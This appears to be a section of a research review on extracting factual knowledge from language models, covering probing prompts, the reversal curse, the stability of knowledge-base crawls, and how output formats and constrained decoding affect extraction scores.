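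Prompt tuning uses known facts, and researchers had assumed that these could not give away the answers to different facts in the test. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, shouldn't help with John Donne's birthplace. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested this assumption by training a simple classifier on the tuning facts, with no language model involved. The classifier used only the words in the subject's name, yet it got 24.6% of LAMA right, and 62.0% of the questions about manufacturers. It had learned that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe and that organisations with "football" in their name tend to belong to FIFA.

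The tuning facts therefore contain usable hints, but a prompt of a few tokens might be unable to store them. Zhong and colleagues tested this by replacing all of BERT's learned weights with random numbers. The resulting network contained no learned facts, so any correct answers had to come from the tuning. AutoPrompt got nothing right on it, but OptiPrompt, the method they introduced, got some facts right. OptiPrompt is a more powerful search because it adjusts the trigger embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. When the researchers randomised only BERT's embeddings, both methods found prompts that produced correct answers, though most of these were the most common answer for the relation.

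AutoPrompt failed on the fully random network, but its prompts could still steer the real BERT toward common answers. For six relations, they produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. For the position a person held, AutoPrompt found the prompt "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", and BERT filled the gap with "bishop" for every person in the test. Prompts weren't allowed to contain answers, but "consecrated" was permitted because it is not itself an answer. Shin and colleagues had already acknowledged that their prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

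Readable prompts can have the same bias. LPAQA's prompts for occupation include "___ and actors X", which hints at the answer. One of its three most heavily weighted prompts for religion is "Y tirthankara X", which uses the term for a spiritual teacher in Jainism. A simple check is to put unrelated or meaningless subjects into a template. If the answer stays the same, it comes from the template.

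Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. They labelled a fact easy if their simple classifier, or a version of BERT that started with random weights or random embeddings, could predict it after training on the tuning facts.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, best single prompt | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
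| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates shrinks from 11 points to 2.4 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt still leads them by 8.7 points there, so better prompts probably bring out some more knowledge. The split between easy and hard facts is only approximate. BERT may actually know many of the easy facts, since the hand-written templates retrieved 41.5% of them without any tuning data, and the hard facts may contain patterns that the three predictors missed.

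These results undermine the lower-bound argument, which assumes that every correct answer reflects something the model learned in training. That assumption fails for tuned prompts, because OptiPrompt gets correct answers even from an untrained network. A tuned prompt's score can support a lower bound only after researchers have ruled out the tuning's own contribution.

Hand-written prompts avoid this problem, but a model can still answer some of them correctly by guessing. For example, BERT can guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome. Zhong and colleagues report that accuracy with hand-written templates falls from 31.1% to 21.8% on a version of LAMA that leaves out facts with such telltale names.

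For someone building a database, a biased prompt can be worse than its average score suggests, because it fails on the subjects that differ from the norm. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the model placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica when given either the AutoPrompt or the OptiPrompt prompt, but correctly placed it in Europe when given LPAQA's.

### When the direction of the question decides

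Some failures remain however carefully a researcher words the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the same order. On questions that followed this order, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts the model had learned with the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the same order and 0.0% in reverse.

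This differs from ordinary prompt sensitivity. In the DirectX example, the correct answer was near the top, and changing the verb was enough to put it first. Here the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same set, so there was no hidden answer for a better paraphrase to recover. Adding more paraphrases to the training data didn't help, nor did including other facts in both orders or changing the model's size.

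The researchers found a similar pattern with real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even though they asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

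The cause is less certain in this experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the text mentions celebrities before their parents much more often than the reverse. They found the same gap in base versions of Llama 1, which weren't trained to protect people's privacy. This suggests that GPT-4's gap isn't only due to privacy training making it less likely to answer. They also note that slightly different prompts might raise the scores.

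Later work suggests that the strength of the reversal curse depends on how a model was trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learned by filling in missing stretches of text, reached about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that more text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. They instead trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which improved performance on reversed questions. GPT-4's result therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successors, which may be trained differently.

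When extracting facts from a model's memory, it helps to start the question with the person or thing that texts usually mention first, often the more famous one. Extraction from text doesn't have this problem. GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt.

### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked for numbers such as river lengths and city populations, phrasing each question in three ways. For a stadium, they asked for its seating capacity, how many spectators it can accommodate, and the total number of seats.

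The researchers measured disagreement with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the three answers divided by their mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a coefficient of 0.41, and identical answers have a coefficient of 0. Smaller models generally varied more than larger ones, but models of every size showed some variation. Part of this variation came from failures to answer, because the researchers counted a missing number as zero.

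They also asked the models to compare two things, for instance whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models usually chose the same answer for all three phrasings of a question. This was an easy test, since for some topics the phrasings differed only in the opening instruction, such as "Only state the name" instead of "Respond with only the name".

Reversing the comparison had a clearer effect. Most models were more accurate when asked which of two things was larger than when asked which was smaller, although both questions depend on the same two numbers. The gap was smaller in larger models and negligible for Qwen3 32B. The order in which the question named the two things mattered even more. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger one was in the position the model tended to choose.

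The models often had the information they needed to compare two things correctly. Ranking the two by the numbers a model gave for each separately was substantially more accurate than asking it to compare them, so a wrong comparison is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts. The size of this difference is uncertain because Lehmann and colleagues scored the numbers generously. They used the answer the model was most confident in out of three, and if a reply contained several numbers, their software took the one closest to the truth.

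Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised the accuracy of comparisons by 5 to 9 points but didn't remove the contradictions. In some of the reasoning the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, reworded questions more freely. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which is harder because its questions require combining several facts. Language models wrote nine new versions of each question, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo then answered all the versions from memory. In one example, Llama correctly named Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld* and starred in *The Exes*, but answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when the question was reworded.

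Rewordings close to the original question were more likely to get a correct answer, which may mean the models had seen the original questions in training. Rewording also produced correct answers to some questions that both models had got wrong. Razavi and colleagues see this as an argument for rewording prompts automatically. But extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, and the experiment included no reruns of the original question for comparison.

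They mainly aimed to predict which wordings would succeed, a task they call prompt sensitivity prediction. Asking the model itself didn't work. The published scores imply that Llama predicted it would answer about 97% of the TriviaQA versions correctly, but it answered only about 48% correctly. A BERT classifier trained on the dataset predicted the outcome correctly 66% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting failure. On HotpotQA, the most accurate method was right 71% of the time. The scores imply that Llama answered only about 11% of those versions correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right about 89% of the time.

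There is no reliable way yet to tell from a question's wording whether a model will answer it correctly. The evidence also doesn't show how much rewording affects current frontier models, since both 2025 studies used much smaller ones.

A more recent test, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), includes frontier models but uses multiple-choice questions. It paraphrases the correct and wrong options separately. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12% to 13% in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Frontier models were sensitive to the phrasing of the options too. The wording of the wrong options should not affect a model that simply recalls the answer and looks for it in the list. The smaller models also failed some multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in their own words, so a wrong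 choice does not prove that a model never learned the fact.

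## How stable is a whole knowledge base drawn from a model's memory?

When researchers rebuild a knowledge base from the same model with the same prompts, its size stays about the same but much of its content changes. The construction method adds to this instability because each answer determines what the program asks next. If the model leaves out a fact once, the program may skip a whole branch of later questions.

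### How a knowledge crawl works

Researchers call the method knowledge crawling, because it follows links between entities much as a search engine's crawler follows links between web pages. GPTKB, the system that Hu and colleagues used to collect 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini in 2024, works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model for all the facts it knows about one seed entity, as triples. Hu and colleagues chose the engineer Vannevar Bush.
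2. Have the same model pick out the named entities among the objects of those triples. MIT, where Bush worked, counts as one, but a date does not.
3. Prompt for triples about each new entity, and repeat. The crawl reached MIT in one step from Bush, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.
4. Consolidate the results by merging different names for the same thing.

The prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. It also suggests giving 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Hu and colleagues added these numbers because the model otherwise returned about as many facts for an obscure subject as for a famous one. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest are close to one of those values, so the size of the knowledge base depends partly on the numbers suggested in the prompt.

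To consolidate the knowledge base, a program merges each relation name into a more common one if the two are similar enough in meaning. This cut the number of relation names from 788,000 to 567,000. The program looks for duplicate people only among those with the same birth date, and merges two entries if their names are similar and at least 30% of their triples match. Many duplicates of other kinds remain. For example, the river Elbe appears under five names, with two different lengths.

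The crawl queried 5.8 million entities and got facts about 2.9 million of them. It took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten rounds, with entities still left to query. They ran the crawl only once but repeated the question about Bush 100 times. The model gave about 21 triples in 52 of those runs and about 38 in another 32.

### Ten identical crawls

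To make repeated crawls practical, Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, restricted each crawl to one of three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They prompted the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic. They crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 and changed nothing between runs.

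They compared runs in two ways. Exact overlap is the number of names that two runs share, divided by the number of distinct names in both:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one of four distinct names, so the overlap is 0.25. For the other measure, two names match if a program scores their similarity in meaning at 0.95 or more out of 1. The measure is the share of names in each run that have a match in the other run, averaged across the two runs. Here Marduk Temple matches Temple of Marduk, so two of the three names in the first run and both names in the second have a match, for an average of 83%.

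The researchers then varied the Babylon crawl, using ten different seeds, ten languages, a temperature of 1, and other models:

| Crawls compared | Average number of entities | Variation in that number | Exact overlap | Close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon, identical runs | 1,670 | 12% | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory*, identical runs | 163 | 18% | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40, identical runs | 274 | 13% | 0.51 | 69.0% |
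| Babylon, ten seeds | 1,683 | 10% | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Babylon, temperature 1 | 1,706 | 8% | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Babylon, three models | 1,122 | 43% | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Babylon, ten languages | 3,896 | 90% | 0.01 | 21.8% |

Variation here is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The row for models covers only the three whose crawls finished.

Identical Babylon runs shared about a third of their combined entities. If two runs are the same size, about half of each run's entities also appear in the other. Including close matches raises that share to 58.3%, so allowing for different names adds only about eight points. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", which seems generous when about 40% of the entities have no close match in another run.

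They also looked at 20 entities that appeared in the first Babylon run but seemed to be missing from the second. Five were in the second run under slightly different names, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". The model had classified two others as ordinary phrases instead of named entities. For three, the second run lacked the fact that had led to the entity in the first. The remaining ten were missing because the second run never found the entity that had led to them in the first.

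All ten runs started with the same prompt about Hammurabi, but the number of triples about him ranged from 14 to 40. Later answers can be quite stable when a crawl reaches the same entity. Only two of the runs have an entry under the name Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, but both entries contain the same seven triples.

The triples varied even more than the entities. Together, the ten runs produced 53,320 distinct triples about Babylon. Of these, 61% appeared in only one run, and about 2% (1,160) appeared in all ten. Some of the differences were only in wording. Well-known subjects were more stable. Exact overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most statements on Wikidata, compared with 0.22 for entities that Wikidata doesn't include.

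Changing the seed or raising the temperature added little to the variation that was already there. Giordano and Razniewski call the method highly robust to both changes, but only in this sense. One crawl seeded with Hammurabi and one seeded with the Hanging Gardens would still differ greatly, and someone comparing them might wrongly blame the seed.

### Crawls that never end

A crawl ends when it has no new entities to ask about. All the English crawls with GPT-4.1-mini ended on their own, and the Babylon ones took about three hours. Runs in seven of the ten languages finished, but the researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs after 96 hours. The model kept producing longer names for things it had already covered. In Italian, for example, it produced "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The finished runs ranged from 412 entities in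 Turkish to 6,016 in Russian.

Of the five other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B, a small European model, did not finish within 96 hours. Teuken's output often broke the required format, and it sometimes repeated a syllable endlessly, with each repetition counted as a new king. Llama 4 Scout invented Wikidata identifiers and produced triples about subjects unrelated to Babylon, such as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. It had produced 2.5 million triples when the researchers stopped it, more than 200 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini, but this larger volume does not mean it contained more knowledge about Babylon.

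The instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects is supposed to prevent this, but models differ in how well they follow it. A model that rarely returns an empty list will keep adding new names to the crawl. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave three models GPTKB's prompt with 100 nonexistent subjects, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

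Whether a crawl finishes also depends on the rest of the software. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026, *GPTKB Studio*) repeated the Babylon crawl with a newer system that uses separate models to identify entities and merge their names. With Llama 3.3 70B, German and Italian crawls now finished. But the crawl with gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in 2025, was still running at a six-hour limit, even with merging switched off.

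### Keeping only what repeats

One remedy, called ensembling, is to run a crawl several times and keep what recurs. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) took nine of the Babylon runs in groups of three and kept only the entities found by all three runs in a group, leaving 689, 564 and 671 entities. Close matches between the groups rose to 75%, from 58.3% for single runs.

Gaining this stability takes three times as many model calls and means discarding more than half of what a typical run finds. For the published versions, the researchers used a looser rule, keeping every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. That left 12,738 triples about Babylon, slightly more than a single run produces on average.

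Ensembling doesn't check whether the triples are true. A model can repeat the same error in every run, and the study did not measure accuracy. The rule also favours famous subjects, because they recur most often, so it suits someone who wants a stable core of triples better than someone looking for obscure facts.

Merging duplicate names during the crawl might be a cheaper way to stabilize the results, since the program would no longer query the same entity under several names. GPTKB Studio reports mixed results. Over three Babylon runs, merging reduced the variation in the number of triples from 14% to 4%, but for *The Big Bang Theory*, variation rose from 6% to 18%. Three runs are too few to estimate variation well, but these results give no reason to expect merging to reliably make crawls more stable.

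### Does rewording the prompt change the crawl?

The 2025 study changed the language of the prompt but not its English wording, which Giordano and Razniewski leave to future work. The language results don't isolate the effect of wording, because switching from English to Turkish also changes which training texts the model draws on, and comparing names across languages adds errors. Even after machine translation into English, exact overlap was only 0.06.

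*Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of English wording. The paper's system collects statements about technical fields, such as machine learning systems, instead of triples, and the test compares several strategies for getting more statements from a model. The simplest keeps asking "What else?", and another asks the model to find gaps in its earlier answers. The most productive splits the field into five subfields and each of those into five more, then questions the model about all 25. With Llama 3.1 405B, this strategy yielded about 20 times as many valid statements as the simplest one.

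To test sensitivity to wording, they changed "subject matter expert" to "domain specialist" and "knowledge points" to "knowledge statements" in the prompts for the subfield strategy. The raw number of statements rose 6.3%, from 4,567 to 4,857, and the ranking of the strategies did not change.

This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The substitutions affected only the strategy that was already far ahead, so a 6% change could hardly have altered its rank. Yang and colleagues also report no reruns of the original prompts, so the change might be no larger than the normal variation between runs. Identical Babylon crawls varied by 12% in their number of entities, although they used a different method and model. Counts also don't show whether the statements themselves changed, and in the Babylon crawls the statements were less stable than the count.

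Yang and colleagues point out that 6.3% is well below the gaps of about ten percentage points they found between models in recall, the share of all the models' pooled statements that one model produced. However, the 6.3% is a relative change in a count, so it can't be compared directly with a gap in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B had an average recall of 36.9%, and 6.3% of that is 2.3 points, slightly more than the 405B version's lead of 2.1 points. If recall grew in proportion to the raw count, choosing between two synonyms could change recall about as much as a nearly sixfold increase in model size.

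Larger changes to the prompt have clearer effects. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski queried models about individual entities without following links, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. They varied how many facts GPTKB's prompt suggests. GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.327 with the smallest numbers and 0.402 when the prompt suggested 33 to 66 facts for popular subjects and 3 to 7 for obscure ones. This difference is much larger than the variation between reruns, since the model's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.012 over five runs of the standard prompt.

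They also tried an older two-step prompt that first asks which relations apply to a subject and then for the value of each. It raised Llama 4 Scout's F1 from 0.114 to 0.198 but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.361 to 0.305. The measured gap between two models can therefore depend on the prompt.

### Comparing two models

One crawl per model is poor evidence of which model knows more. In the Babylon experiment, identical runs of GPT-4.1-mini had a standard deviation of about 200 entities, so two runs could easily differ by 500. GPT-4.1-mini led the other two models that finished by more than that. But gpt-oss-120b averaged 960 entities and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 737, and that gap could be chance if their runs vary as much as GPT-4.1-mini's.

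Comparing the contents of two models' knowledge bases is harder still, because most of the mismatch would also have appeared between reruns of a single model. Exact overlap was 0.27 across models and 0.33 across reruns of one model. The cross-model figure rests on only two runs of each model, and it may include pairs of runs from the same model, which would raise it.

The large crawls are even less comparable. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, collected 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, got 38.4 million from the newer GPT-5.1 for $6,992. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 knows less. The second project's prompt suggested 25 to 50 facts for popular subjects instead of 50 to 100, and its software merged duplicates as it went, reducing 2.3 million names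 to 1.6 million entities. Without that merging, the knowledge base would have listed 365 members of the eurozone instead of 30. (The true number is 21.)

Even a well-controlled difference may reflect how much a model states rather than how much it has stored. In *Beyond Questions*, F1 with the same prompt fell from 0.417 for GPT-5.1 to 0.234 for GPT-5.2, then rose to 0.443 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine OpenAI models tested but low recall, so it probably left out facts it still stored. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31% with higher reasoning effort, and it left far fewer subjects blank.

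To compare models fairly, researchers need to run several crawls per model, with the same stopping rule and the same method of merging names, so they can check whether models differ more than reruns of the same model do. They should also use more than one prompt wording. When an entity appears in only one model's knowledge base, researchers can ask the other model about it directly, since that model's crawl may never have reached it.

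## How do instructions and output formats change what is extracted from a text?

The instruction and the output format affect which facts a model returns, how it labels them and whether another program can read the answer. A poor choice of either can severely lower a model's score even when it interprets the text correctly.

### One sentence, five prompts

Take the sentence "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and later taught at the Sorbonne in Paris." This invented example shows how a model might respond to five different requests:

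| Request | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Extract all facts as triples | (Marie Curie, grew up in, Warsaw), (Marie Curie, taught at, Sorbonne), (Sorbonne, located in, Paris) |
| Use only these labels: place of birth, residence, employer | (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), (Marie Curie, residence, Paris), (Marie Curie, employer, Sorbonne) |
| Use the same labels, each with a definition that requires an explicit statement in the text | (Marie Curie, residence, Warsaw), (Marie Curie, employer, Sorbonne) |
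| Fill in the field "year of death" | 1934 |
| Fill in the same field, but write null if the text does not give the year | null |

With open extraction, the model chooses its own relation names, so "taught at" in one document may become "professor at" in the next. A closed list of relations makes the names uniform but loses facts that no label covers, such as the location of the Sorbonne.

When a prompt gives a label without a definition, what counts as a match depends on the model. Warsaw is Curie's birthplace and 1934 is the right year, but neither fact is in the sentence, so including them is a problem if the records are supposed to show what a document contains.

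### Three failures behind one F1 score

Suppose the reference answer is (Marie Curie, employer, Sorbonne). A model might misread the sentence and return Warsaw as the employer. It might find the right fact but label it "taught at". Or it might produce the correct triple in JSON with a missing bracket, which the program loading the records would reject. Under strict matching, all three answers score zero.

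A better model or a clearer instruction may help when the model misreads the text, while a list of labels or more lenient matching can fix a naming problem. Software should handle formatting errors such as a missing bracket.

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned small models to name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. One version of SmolLM3 3B scored zero on all nine benchmarks because it wrote out its reasoning where the label should have been. Another version, trained and prompted with two demonstrations, averaged 0.78. A version of Qwen2.5 3B scored only 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong benchmarks, even though the prompt listed the permitted ones. Neither low score fairly measures how well the model understood the sentences.

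It can be hard to tell whether a model misread a text or understood it but chose the wrong label. In a passage about portraits of "two brothers", one model labelled the brothers' relationship "relative_of" instead of "sibling_of", which is true but less specific than the reference answer.

### Two JSON templates for the same heart reports

Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, tested how much a template's layout matters. They used 1,342 Portuguese reports on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. For each report, the models had to fill ten fields, covering two pressure measurements, FFR and iFR, at five locations. Both measurements indicate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow.

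The reports gave no value for 86% of the fields, so a program that left every field blank would be right 86% of the time. Morgado and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the output had a valid format, whether the model filled the right fields, and whether the values were exactly right.

They wrote two templates. The flat one lists ten separate fields, such as "Coronária_Direita_FFR" for the right coronary artery. The grouped one has an entry for each artery, with FFR and iFR inside it. These are the F1 scores for filling the right fields, without demonstrations:

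| Model | Flat template | Grouped template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.878 | 0.817 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.874 | 0.714 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.880 | 0.692 |

The four models appear equally good with the flat template but differ by up to 19 points with the grouped one. The published precision and recall imply that, with the flat template, Mistral filled about 250 fields that should have been empty, compared with about 790 with the grouped template.

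GPT-OSS was the most stable, but it was also the largest of the four models, so the study can't show whether its size or its training explains its stability. The results come from one hospital and two templates. Some rows in the published table are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors, but this doesn't affect the figures above.

Every prompt included a rule to write null if the report gave no value or in case of doubt. Morgado and colleagues didn't run the prompts without this rule, so its effect is unknown. Even with the rule, Llama filled about 240 fields that should have been empty.

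A further safeguard was to discard any value that did not appear in the report. This slightly lowered F1, partly because the models had corrected typing errors. For example, when a report had ",93", the model returned 0.93 and the check discarded it.

### Twelve ways to write down an entity

The choice of format can also require a skill that has little to do with reading. Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026), in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, compared twelve output formats for finding terms such as proteins and diseases and labelling their type. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, on eight biomedical datasets. These are some of the results for Qwen when it was learning all twelve formats together:

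| Format | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One question per entity type | Type: protein. Answer: ["BCL6"] | 0.78 |
| Triples | BCL6; is a; protein | 0.78 |
| JSON with text and type | {"text": "BCL6", "type": "protein"} | 0.74 |
| Python code | A short program that adds each entity to a list | 0.56 |
| Character positions | {"span": [27, 31], "type": "protein"} | 0.10 |

The last format requires the model to count characters, which it did badly. In one text, the word "corneal" starts at character 111, but the model gave a position five characters too early, which picks out "less co". It apparently found the right word but miscounted. Developers who need positions can ask for the word itself and have an ordinary program find its position, though they will need a rule for words that occur more than once.

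Differences among the formats that reproduce the text were mostly small. But one result shows that a model can score poorly because it mislabels terms it has correctly found. After training on the triple format alone, Qwen had an F1 of 0.06 on a dataset whose only label is "anatomy". It correctly picked out terms such as "lung tumors" but labelled them as diseases. After training on all twelve formats, it scored 0.87 on the same dataset with the same triple format.

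Epron and colleagues point out that a lung tumour can count as a body part or a disease, depending on the dataset's guidelines. That is a good reason to define labels, but they did not test definitions, and their prompt named the guidelines without explaining them. Christou and Tsoumakas cite GoLLIE, a 2024 system, as evidence that including guidelines in the prompt helps. However, GoLLIE's developers fine-tuned the model to use guidelines, so its results don't show how definitions would affect a model without that training.

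### Does listing the allowed labels help?

Christou and Tsoumakas tested five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters. They wrote ten versions of the request, ranging from "How is X related to Y?" to an instruction to extract the semantic relation, and assigned one at random to each sentence. This keeps the results from depending on a single wording. But they did not report scores for each version, so readers can't tell from the experiment how much the wording mattered.

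In one comparison, leaving the list of allowed labels out of the prompt raised F1 by an average of 3.2 points. The gain was 4.7 points for models with fewer than a billion parameters and 2.1 for those with three billion. The effect varied widely between datasets, from a gain of 12.9 points on one with four relations to a loss of 1.5 on one with five. The models gave a valid label about 88% of the time with or without the list.

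This is probably because fine-tuning had already taught the models the labels. A model without this training can't know whether a dataset uses "org:founded" or "inception", so the result is not a reason to leave the list of labels out of an ordinary prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only with the list. On the two literary benchmarks, about 13% of GPT-5.4's answers and 10% of Claude's were still not valid labels.

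Scores also depend on which relations are on the list. One of those benchmarks, based on fiction, has an official list of 48 relations, but GPT-4o, which annotated the texts, added 90 labels of its own, such as "betrothed_to" and "student_of". When Christou and Tsoumakas rescored the same answers with the extra labels treated as "no relation", GPT-5.4's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.44 and Claude's from 0.33 to 0.45, while the fine-tuned models gained only about one point.

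The extra labels account for only 2.3% of the relations in the test, so their removal from the reference can't explain the gain. GPT-5.4 and Claude must often have chosen one of them where the reference had something else. Schema designers should therefore avoid labels that overlap in meaning, or at least explain how to choose between them.

### How constrained decoding works

A prompt can ask for a format, but the model may not follow it. Constrained decoding makes the output fit a schema. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

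P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) / Z_t if token s_t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here P(s_t) is the model's original probability for the token, and Z_t is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

In the Curie example, suppose the model is about to write the relation and each label is a single token. The model gives "taught at" a probability of 0.5, "employer" 0.3, "residence" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. If the schema allows only "employer" and "residence", Z_t is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The probability of "employer" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the naming failure can no longer occur.

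For a complete correct answer Y*, the probabilities multiply:

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / ∏ Z_t

Each Z_t is at most 1, so the constraint never makes the correct answer less probable. This proof applies only if the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same and the schema allows the correct answer.

A schema that doesn't allow for missing values can easily break the second condition. Suppose a text doesn't give Curie's year of death, but the field for it accepts only numbers. Without that restriction, the model gives null a probability of 0.90, 1934 a probability of 0.08 and other years 0.02. With null excluded, the probability of 1934 rises to 0.80. The resulting record is valid but contains a year that isn't in the text, so a schema needs to allow null wherever information may be missing.

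*The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes a similar risk in small models. Format constraints helped when they removed syntax errors, but hurt when they turned a visible formatting failure into a correctly formatted wrong answer.

### Does forcing the format cost accuracy?

The evidence on constrained decoding is mixed, partly because some comparisons change the prompt as well as the decoding. In the angiography study, F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.723 for GPT-OSS and from 0.874 to 0.591 for Mistral with constrained decoding. Morgado and colleagues also removed the template from the prompt and moved many of the instructions into the schema's field descriptions, so the drops can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

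The constrained outputs also contained many values that were not in the reports. GPT-OSS filled about 760 fields that should have been empty, and the check against the report text removed about 540 of these. The check raised precision from 0.66 to 0.86, though it had helped little without the constraint.

Another model, MedLlama, produced 1,342 outputs without the format constraint, and none were usable. The constraint made every output valid, but without demonstrations the model found almost none of the measurements.

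*The Format Tax* (2026) tested the same prompts with and without constrained decoding, across 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect on accuracy, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format, without constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and letter puzzles, where constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding given the same prompt.

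On reasoning tasks, the loss in accuracy seems to come mainly from asking the model to work in a structured format. Letting it reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovers most of the loss. Even strong models can be affected. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that structured output lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 5.3 points.

Extraction usually requires less reasoning, and the few direct tests suggest that the effect of constrained decoding depends on the model and the schema. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracted records from auction catalogues, constrained decoding slightly improved results for most models, but InternVL3.5 scored 0.69 with it and 0.71 without. Compressed models running on local hardware produced no valid JSON without it.

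*ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions using the structured-output modes of commercial providers. The providers rejected some schemas, for example because they were too complex. Accuracy sometimes fell even when the output was valid, especially in long extractions that required the model to connect different parts of a document.

When models generate JSON from instructions, constraining the output also helps in some tests and hurts in others. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 100 requests, each with its own schema. Enforcing the exact schema worked better than enforcing only general JSON rules, which worked better than no constraint. But in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which used records such as orders and invoices, the constraint raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% and cut the first-attempt accuracy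 of Hermes 4 405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. A team whose model already produces valid JSON should therefore compare constrained and unconstrained output on its own documents before adopting the constraint.

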